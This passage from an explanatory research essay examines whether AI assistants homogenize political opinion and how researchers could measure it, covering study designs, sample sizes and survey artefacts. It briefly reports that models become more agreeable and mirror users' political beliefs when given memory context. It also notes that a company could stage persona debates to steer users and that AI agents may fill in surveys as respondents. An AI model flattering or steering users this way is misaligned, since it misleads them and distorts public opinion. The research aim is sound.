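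An assistant's answer often mixes facts and values. For example, it might correctly report that economists expect a rent cap to reduce the supply of housing, then advise voting against the cap. That advice also depends on how much weight to give current tenants compared with future ones, which economists have no special authority to decide.

### Minority views and a few companies

In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, Mihm (2026) argues that models have a built-in bias toward conventional wisdom because they produce the most likely answer given their training data. Conventional wisdom can be wrong about values as well as facts. Matthews recounts that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Smith could express the same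 views on air without trouble.

Even modest convergence could greatly reduce the number of people who hold unusual views. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and everyone moves a tenth of the way toward the average. The share of people more than two of the original standard deviations above the average would fall from 2.3% to 1.3%, a drop of more than 40%. Some of the lost views would be conspiracy theories, but others might be early versions of opinions that most people would later accept, and nobody can reliably tell which in advance.

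Control by a few companies adds a different risk, because they could deliberately change the shared answer. Roper, in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, argues that society has swapped media owners for AI owners who have even less interest in challenging the powerful. Levitz's worst case is an authoritarian government that programs the major assistants to support its account of events.

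Grok's reply about the Minneapolis shooting suggests that owners don't fully control what their models produce. But the audit of Grok's explanations on X showed that owners have some control. Users may not see how owners use it. *What happens when we start asking AI instead of each other?* (Findlay, 2026) calls for audits of what each model "knows" before people come to treat machines as the final judges of truth.

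Assistants could also weaken the sources they depend on. Levitz points out that chatbots already take revenue from news organizations, which will produce fewer verified reports as a result. An expert consensus that nobody pays to update would become less reliable, even if assistants still summarized it faithfully.

### Assistants with several voices

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues proposed replacing the single voice of today's assistants with several "personas" that answer side by side. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, and users can adjust how many voices appear and how much they differ. A voter who asked about the water bond would have to weigh competing answers, which should make it harder to adopt one verdict as a cue.

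The personas would usually run on the same underlying model, so they could differ in tone and emphasis but make the same factual mistakes. If the errors of four personas had a correlation of 0.8, then by the formula above they would be worth only about 1.2 independent sources. Running the personas on models from different companies would help more, but only to the extent that those models' errors differ.

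Several voices can also be more persuasive than one. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions on contested topics more than a single agent did. If the personas mostly agreed, users could feel pressure to conform. A company could also design what looks like a debate to lead users to the conclusion it wanted. Ghosh and colleagues call this a more sophisticated form of manipulation than a single voice allows.

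Comparing answers takes effort, and many people use assistants to save effort. Users might also learn to ignore a persona whose objections they can predict, or choose only personas whose disagreement they find comfortable. People with little time or interest are the most likely to take a cue on an obscure ballot measure, and they may also be the first to turn off the extra personas.

Other proposals change the model instead of the display. One would let users steer an assistant toward their own values. This protects minority views, but it is also a form of tailoring, so it could reinforce existing divisions. Another would vary the answers across users in proportion to the range of views people hold. This would prevent one answer from dominating, but opinions could still converge almost as fast, as the earlier example of randomly scattered answers showed.

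Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested plural systems with automated scores or expert ratings. Almost nothing is known about how people would use them over months.

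## How could homogenization be measured?

To find out whether assistants make opinions more alike, researchers would have to separate the effect of an assistant's cue from the effect of its arguments, measure the spread of opinions as well as the average, and follow people outside the laboratory. Existing studies have done some of these things, but usually with too few people to detect a modest fall in spread.

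### Isolating the cue

A basic experiment would randomly assign people to see an assistant's position on an issue, its arguments, both, or neither, and then ask for their opinion. The position would be a single line, such as "ChatGPT recommends a yes vote." The arguments would be the assistant's text with its name and verdict removed. Other participants would see the position of their party's leaders or of a panel of policy experts on the same issues, again with or without the arguments. The party-leader experiment by Tappin and colleagues is a good template because it covered 24 issues, so one unusual topic is unlikely to decide the result.

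Researchers could test whether arguments partly replace the cue by comparing the cue's effect on people who saw the arguments with its effect on people who didn't. Detecting a difference between these two effects takes twice as many people per group as detecting a single effect of the same size, because the calculation uses four group averages instead of two.

In an experiment, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) separated the speaker's influence from the message's by having an actor record immigration speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump word for word. They also played presidential speeches with no ideological content to check whether just hearing the leader changed opinions. The leaders had influence beyond their words when they gave members of their own party an unexpected message. A similar experiment on assistants would include a nonpolitical answer under the assistant's name.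 It should also cover some issues on which the assistant's position would surprise its users.

A warning about bias, like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison used, would also test whether the cue depends on trust. If it does, the warning should reduce the effect of a position stated without arguments more than the effect of a full answer with arguments.

An assistant would be the dominant source of cues on an issue if its position moved opinion across the population more than any other source's did. Suppose the experiment shows that a party's position moves the people who hear it by 0.3 SDs and an assistant's moves them by 0.1 SDs. On a national issue where 60% of people hear the party's position and 10% hear the assistant's, the average effects across the population are 0.18 and 0.01 SDs. On an obscure ballot measure where 5% hear from the party and 20% ask the assistant, they are 0.015 and 0.02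 SDs. The assistant would be dominant on the ballot measure, even though the party's position has three times the effect on each person who hears it.

A stricter test would show people an assistant and their own party taking opposite sides. If most people in each party moved toward the assistant on most issues, it would be dominant even if it reached no more people than the parties did.

### Measures of spread

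Besides the standard deviation and the partisan gap, a study should report how strongly people's answers on different issues are correlated. Two people who disagree about taxes may agree about policing, but such agreement becomes rarer if people's views on one issue increasingly predict their views on others.

A single left-right score can hide growing agreement on individual issues. Suppose researchers average positions on ten issues, each with a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and every pair of issues has a correlation of 0.2. The average has an SD of 0.53. If assistants cut the SD on every issue by 10% but raised the correlations to 0.3, the SD of the average would rise to 0.55. People's overall scores would be more spread out even though they agreed more on each issue.

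Assistants could plausibly have this effect because their own answers fall fairly consistently on one political side. Aldahoul and colleagues coded answers to 46 policy questions as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and calculated the variance of each respondent's answers, which is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter scored about 0.79, which corresponds to giving about 73% of answers on the same side. The average model scored 0.60, or about 82% on the same side, which is similar to strong partisans.

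In the source-following model, correlations between issues don't change if everyone gives the assistant the same weight. They can rise if some people follow it on many issues and others ignore it, because the followers share a set of positions. Researchers should therefore ask the same people about many issues and make advance predictions about correlations as well as gaps.

### Changes that only look like convergence

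Ceiling effects occur when people reach the top of a scale and cannot register further increases. Suppose five people rate a policy at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 on a scale that ends at 100, and all become more favorable by 20 points. They can only answer 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, so the standard deviation falls from 14.1 to 8.0 although nobody's view has moved closer to anyone else's. Floor effects do the same at the bottom of the scale. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted political argument, anticipated both problems in its measures of support for democratic norms and political intolerance.

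The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, because the average determines the standard deviation (SD). If support rises from 80% to 90%, the SD must fall from 40 points to 30. To study spread, researchers therefore need scales with many points and issues on which few people start near either end.

Measurement error is another source of false convergence. People answer somewhat carelessly, which adds random variation to their true opinions. If true opinions have an SD of 20 and the errors have an SD of 15, the survey shows an SD of 25. Now compare two possible effects of a conversation with an assistant:

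| What the conversation changes | SD of true opinions | SD of errors | SD in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 25.0 |
| Opinions become 10% more alike | 18 | 15 | 23.4 |
| People only answer more carefully | 20 | 12 | 23.3 |

The survey results are almost identical. Asking about each issue in several ways would let researchers estimate each group's errors and subtract them.

Regression to the mean affects studies that sort people by their first answer. Extreme answers are often partly due to chance, so the same people tend to give more moderate answers the next time. In the example, true opinions account for 64% of the variance in the survey. A group that first scored 30 points above average would score only about 19 points above it the second time, even if nobody's opinion had changed. The gap between initial supporters and opponents would shrink by more than a third,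 while the SD of all respondents' answers stayed the same.

A control group solves this problem because its members regress to the mean just as much. It also removes the effect of answering the same survey twice, but not a ceiling effect that appears only because the treated group moved. And a control conversation about travel, like the one Hewitt and colleagues used, doesn't make people think harder about taxes. A second control group that spent the same time reading neutral facts about the issue would help separate careful answering from convergence.

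### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, answers follow a bell curve, and nobody took an earlier survey. The number of people needed in each group is

7.85 / [ln(new SD / old SD)]²

for a change in SD, and

15.7 / d²

for an average shift of d SDs. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level and the 80% chance. The table also includes the partisan gap from the earlier example, in which two equal parties are 20 points apart and each has an SD of 15.

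| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| SD falls by 10% | 700 |
| SD falls by 2% | 19,000 |
| Partisan gap falls by 10% | 3,500 |
| Partisan gap falls by 2% | 88,000 |
| Average moves by 0.1 SDs | 1,600 |
| Average moves by 0.02 SDs | 39,000 |

The source-following model predicts a fall in SD of about 2% if a random fifth of people ask an assistant whose position is the average opinion and give it a weight of 0.1. It would therefore be unsurprising if a study of 2,000 people missed such a fall.

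Surveying the same people beforehand reduces these numbers. If their first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answers cuts the 39,000 to about 14,000 and the 19,000 to about 11,000.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment with 600 to 900 people in three groups. One group would have no access to the study's assistant, another would use it freely, and the third would use a version instructed to present several perspectives. With 200 to 300 people per group, and without adjusting for earlier answers, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall in standard deviation of about 15% to 18% or more, so finding no change would be weak evidence against modest convergence.

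Researchers can make null results more informative by deciding beforehand what effect would be too small to matter. Aldahoul and colleagues did this for average shifts. They also assigned extra conversations to the models that behaved naturally, because they expected the effect of those models to be hardest to detect.

### Experiments and accidents in ordinary life

Each way of studying real use relies on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise.

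| Design | What differs | What researchers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Random people get an offer to use an assistant, or to stop | The offer changes opinions only by changing use, and has the opposite effect on nobody's use |
| Long panel | Some people take up an assistant and others don't | Opinions in both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way |
| Model update | One assistant's answers change | Its users would otherwise have changed like other people, and do not switch because of the update |
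| Outage | An assistant is unavailable for some hours | The timing is unrelated to political events, and few people use a substitute |
| National ban | One country loses an assistant | Opinions there would otherwise have followed those in similar countries, and people obey the ban |

To study homogenization, researchers need groups whose opinions have parallel trends in spread as well as in averages. With many years of earlier surveys, they could check whether the trends were parallel before the change.

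**Encouragement.** This design needs the fewest assumptions because researchers choose at random who gets the offer. But many people ignore offers. If an offer changes use for 40% of people, an effect of 0.02 SDs on them becomes 0.008 SDs across the whole group, and the study needs about 245,000 people per group instead of 39,000. Dividing the overall effect by 40%, as Velez and colleagues did with their own exposure figure, gives the average shift among the people who responded to the offer, but this does not work for the SD. Researchers would have to estimate these people's average opinion and average squared opinion, with and without the assistant, and calculate the SD from those.

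Giving people access to an AI assistant may not be enough to change their political opinions. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) describes an experiment in which Chen and Yang gave Chinese internet users tools to get around censorship. The tools alone did not increase demand for uncensored news, but adding encouragement to use it changed people's knowledge and political beliefs. Encouraging people to ask an assistant about politics would similarly produce larger effects, but the experiment would no longer measure what they do on their own.

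Paying existing users to stop using an assistant comes closer to measuring how their normal use influences them. Some would turn to a rival assistant or read AI summaries in search results, so researchers would need to track all AI use. Participants may also pass on what they learn to friends in the control group. Randomizing whole towns would capture this social influence, but it would require more people because residents of a town tend to think alike. With 100 people surveyed in each town and a correlation of 0.02 between residents' opinions, the study would need about three times as many people as one that randomized individuals.

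Panel studies, which follow the same people for years, would show whether effects build up. But people may start using an assistant just when they become curious about politics, and the effects of the two would be hard to separate. Dropout is also a problem, because if people with extreme views leave the panel, the standard deviation of opinions falls even though no one has changed their mind. Researchers should therefore compare the same people in every wave and study who leaves.

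A company could release a new model to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else. Researchers could then survey both groups and compare their answers without assuming that the groups' opinions would have changed in the same way without the update. Outside researchers cannot arrange this themselves and usually have to compare users of different assistants.

**Outages.** The AI Incident and Disruption Archive lists 5,868 incidents at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), which introduces the archive, counts 709 disruptions at AI model companies that were relevant to software developers and lasted between one hour and one day. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of Ethereum addresses releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, so outages interrupt some work. Wu could not tell from the data whether people switched to another assistant.

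Outages of AI assistants are probably too short to reveal changes in public opinion. Suppose an outage on the eve of an election stops 2% of voters from asking about a ballot measure, and each answer would have moved a voter's opinion by 0.1 standard deviations. The average opinion would change by 0.002 standard deviations, and detecting that would require nearly four million people in each group. A survey during an outage could more easily show which sources people use instead.

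**Bans.** Italy blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all. Italian developers became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days, then recovered. Searches for virtual private networks and use of the anonymity tool Tor rose, which suggests that people soon got around the ban. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an organization, and only in one of four measures of output, so even this short-lived effect is uncertain. A study of opinions would also have to separate the effect of losing the assistant from the effect of news coverage of the ban.

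### Matching answers to opinions

A change in users' opinions is much stronger evidence of an assistant's influence if its answers changed in the same direction shortly before. Researchers could ask assistants the same political questions every month and include those questions in a panel survey of the public. If an update changed an assistant's answers on rent control but not on gun control, its users' views on gun control would serve as a comparison. The timing would also show whether the assistant was influencing its users or following a wider change in opinion.

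Researchers should ask the questions through real accounts, as in the Princeton audit, because blank accounts can miss how answers are tailored to the user. MIT researchers collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model and found that this context made four of five models more agreeable. A condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. The context made models mirror users' political beliefs more only when the models could infer those beliefs accurately. Researchers should also record the assistant's position at the end of a conversation, since in the debates run by Jiang and colleagues the model's position moved much further than the person's.

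Audits would be more realistic if they used questions that real people have asked. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations with older ChatGPT models and put the users' questions to five newer models from other companies. Three AI judges then labeled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral. All the newer models leaned further left than the original answers, by 1 to 17 percentage points. But the judges' agreement averaged only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An audit that tracks small changes should keep the same judges and questions, and have people check a sample of the labels.

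Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million AI responses about an election. An audit this large can measure small differences between answers very precisely. To measure homogenization of opinion, however, researchers also need to know who received which answers and what those people thought before and after.

### Privacy and access to company data

Political conversations can reveal people's health, religion and immigration status as well as how they vote. The proposed six-month experiment would record only the topics of conversations, which protects privacy but doesn't show which side the assistant took. Software on each participant's device could score the assistant's position and send researchers only the topic, date and score.

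Test questions asked through real users' accounts may also enter the assistant's memory and change its later answers. Columbia Journalism Review reports that users have less control over what chatbots store about them than companies have promised. Participants should be able to see the questions beforehand, and researchers should check whether deleting the questions afterward removes their influence.

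Companies hold the best data on reach. An independent body could match survey answers to usage records and release only group averages. Researchers would never see the conversations, and the company would never see the survey answers. Researchers can avoid depending on companies by building their own platform, as in the eight-week field experiment, but then they have to persuade people to use it instead of their usual assistants.

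### When chatbots answer the survey

People sometimes use chatbots to fill in surveys, which can make opinions look more alike than they are. If 4% of answers came from a chatbot that always gave the public's average opinion, the standard deviation (SD) would fall by 2%, the same size as the small effect that would take 19,000 people per group to detect. If the chatbot's answer were more than about 1 SD from the average, the SD would rise instead.

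Estimates of how often survey participants use AI to write their answers vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey with 250 people and found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one open-ended answer, but could not confirm that they had. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk.

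Much of the difference comes from what the studies counted. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers from AI agents that complete a whole survey, either after a person gives them the link or on their own inside a survey company's panel. They argue that evidence of people using AI for help doesn't show that autonomous agents have infiltrated panels. But one of the researchers works for Prolific, which also funded the study that found few AI responses. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify that study because Prolific has not shared its detection tool.

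Even when survey respondents only use an AI assistant to help with their answers, this is a serious problem for research on homogenization, and a control group may not solve it. People given free access to an assistant may also be more likely to use it for the survey. The treated group's answers would then become more alike because of how they completed the survey, rather than because their opinions had.

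Several safeguards can reduce the problem. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of AI use, and none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid AI appeared to use it. But blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Aldahoul and colleagues hid a word in their survey that would show up if someone pasted the text into a chatbot, and excluded 45 people who triggered it. NORC, a survey research organization, has built a detector for AI-written answers to open-ended questions and reports more than 99% precision, meaning that nearly all the answers it flags are AI-written. That figure doesn't measure how many AI-written answers it misses.

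The main outcomes should be ratings on fixed scales, and a random subsample should be interviewed in person. If opinions grew more alike in the online survey but not in the interviews, researchers would have good reason to suspect the online answers.
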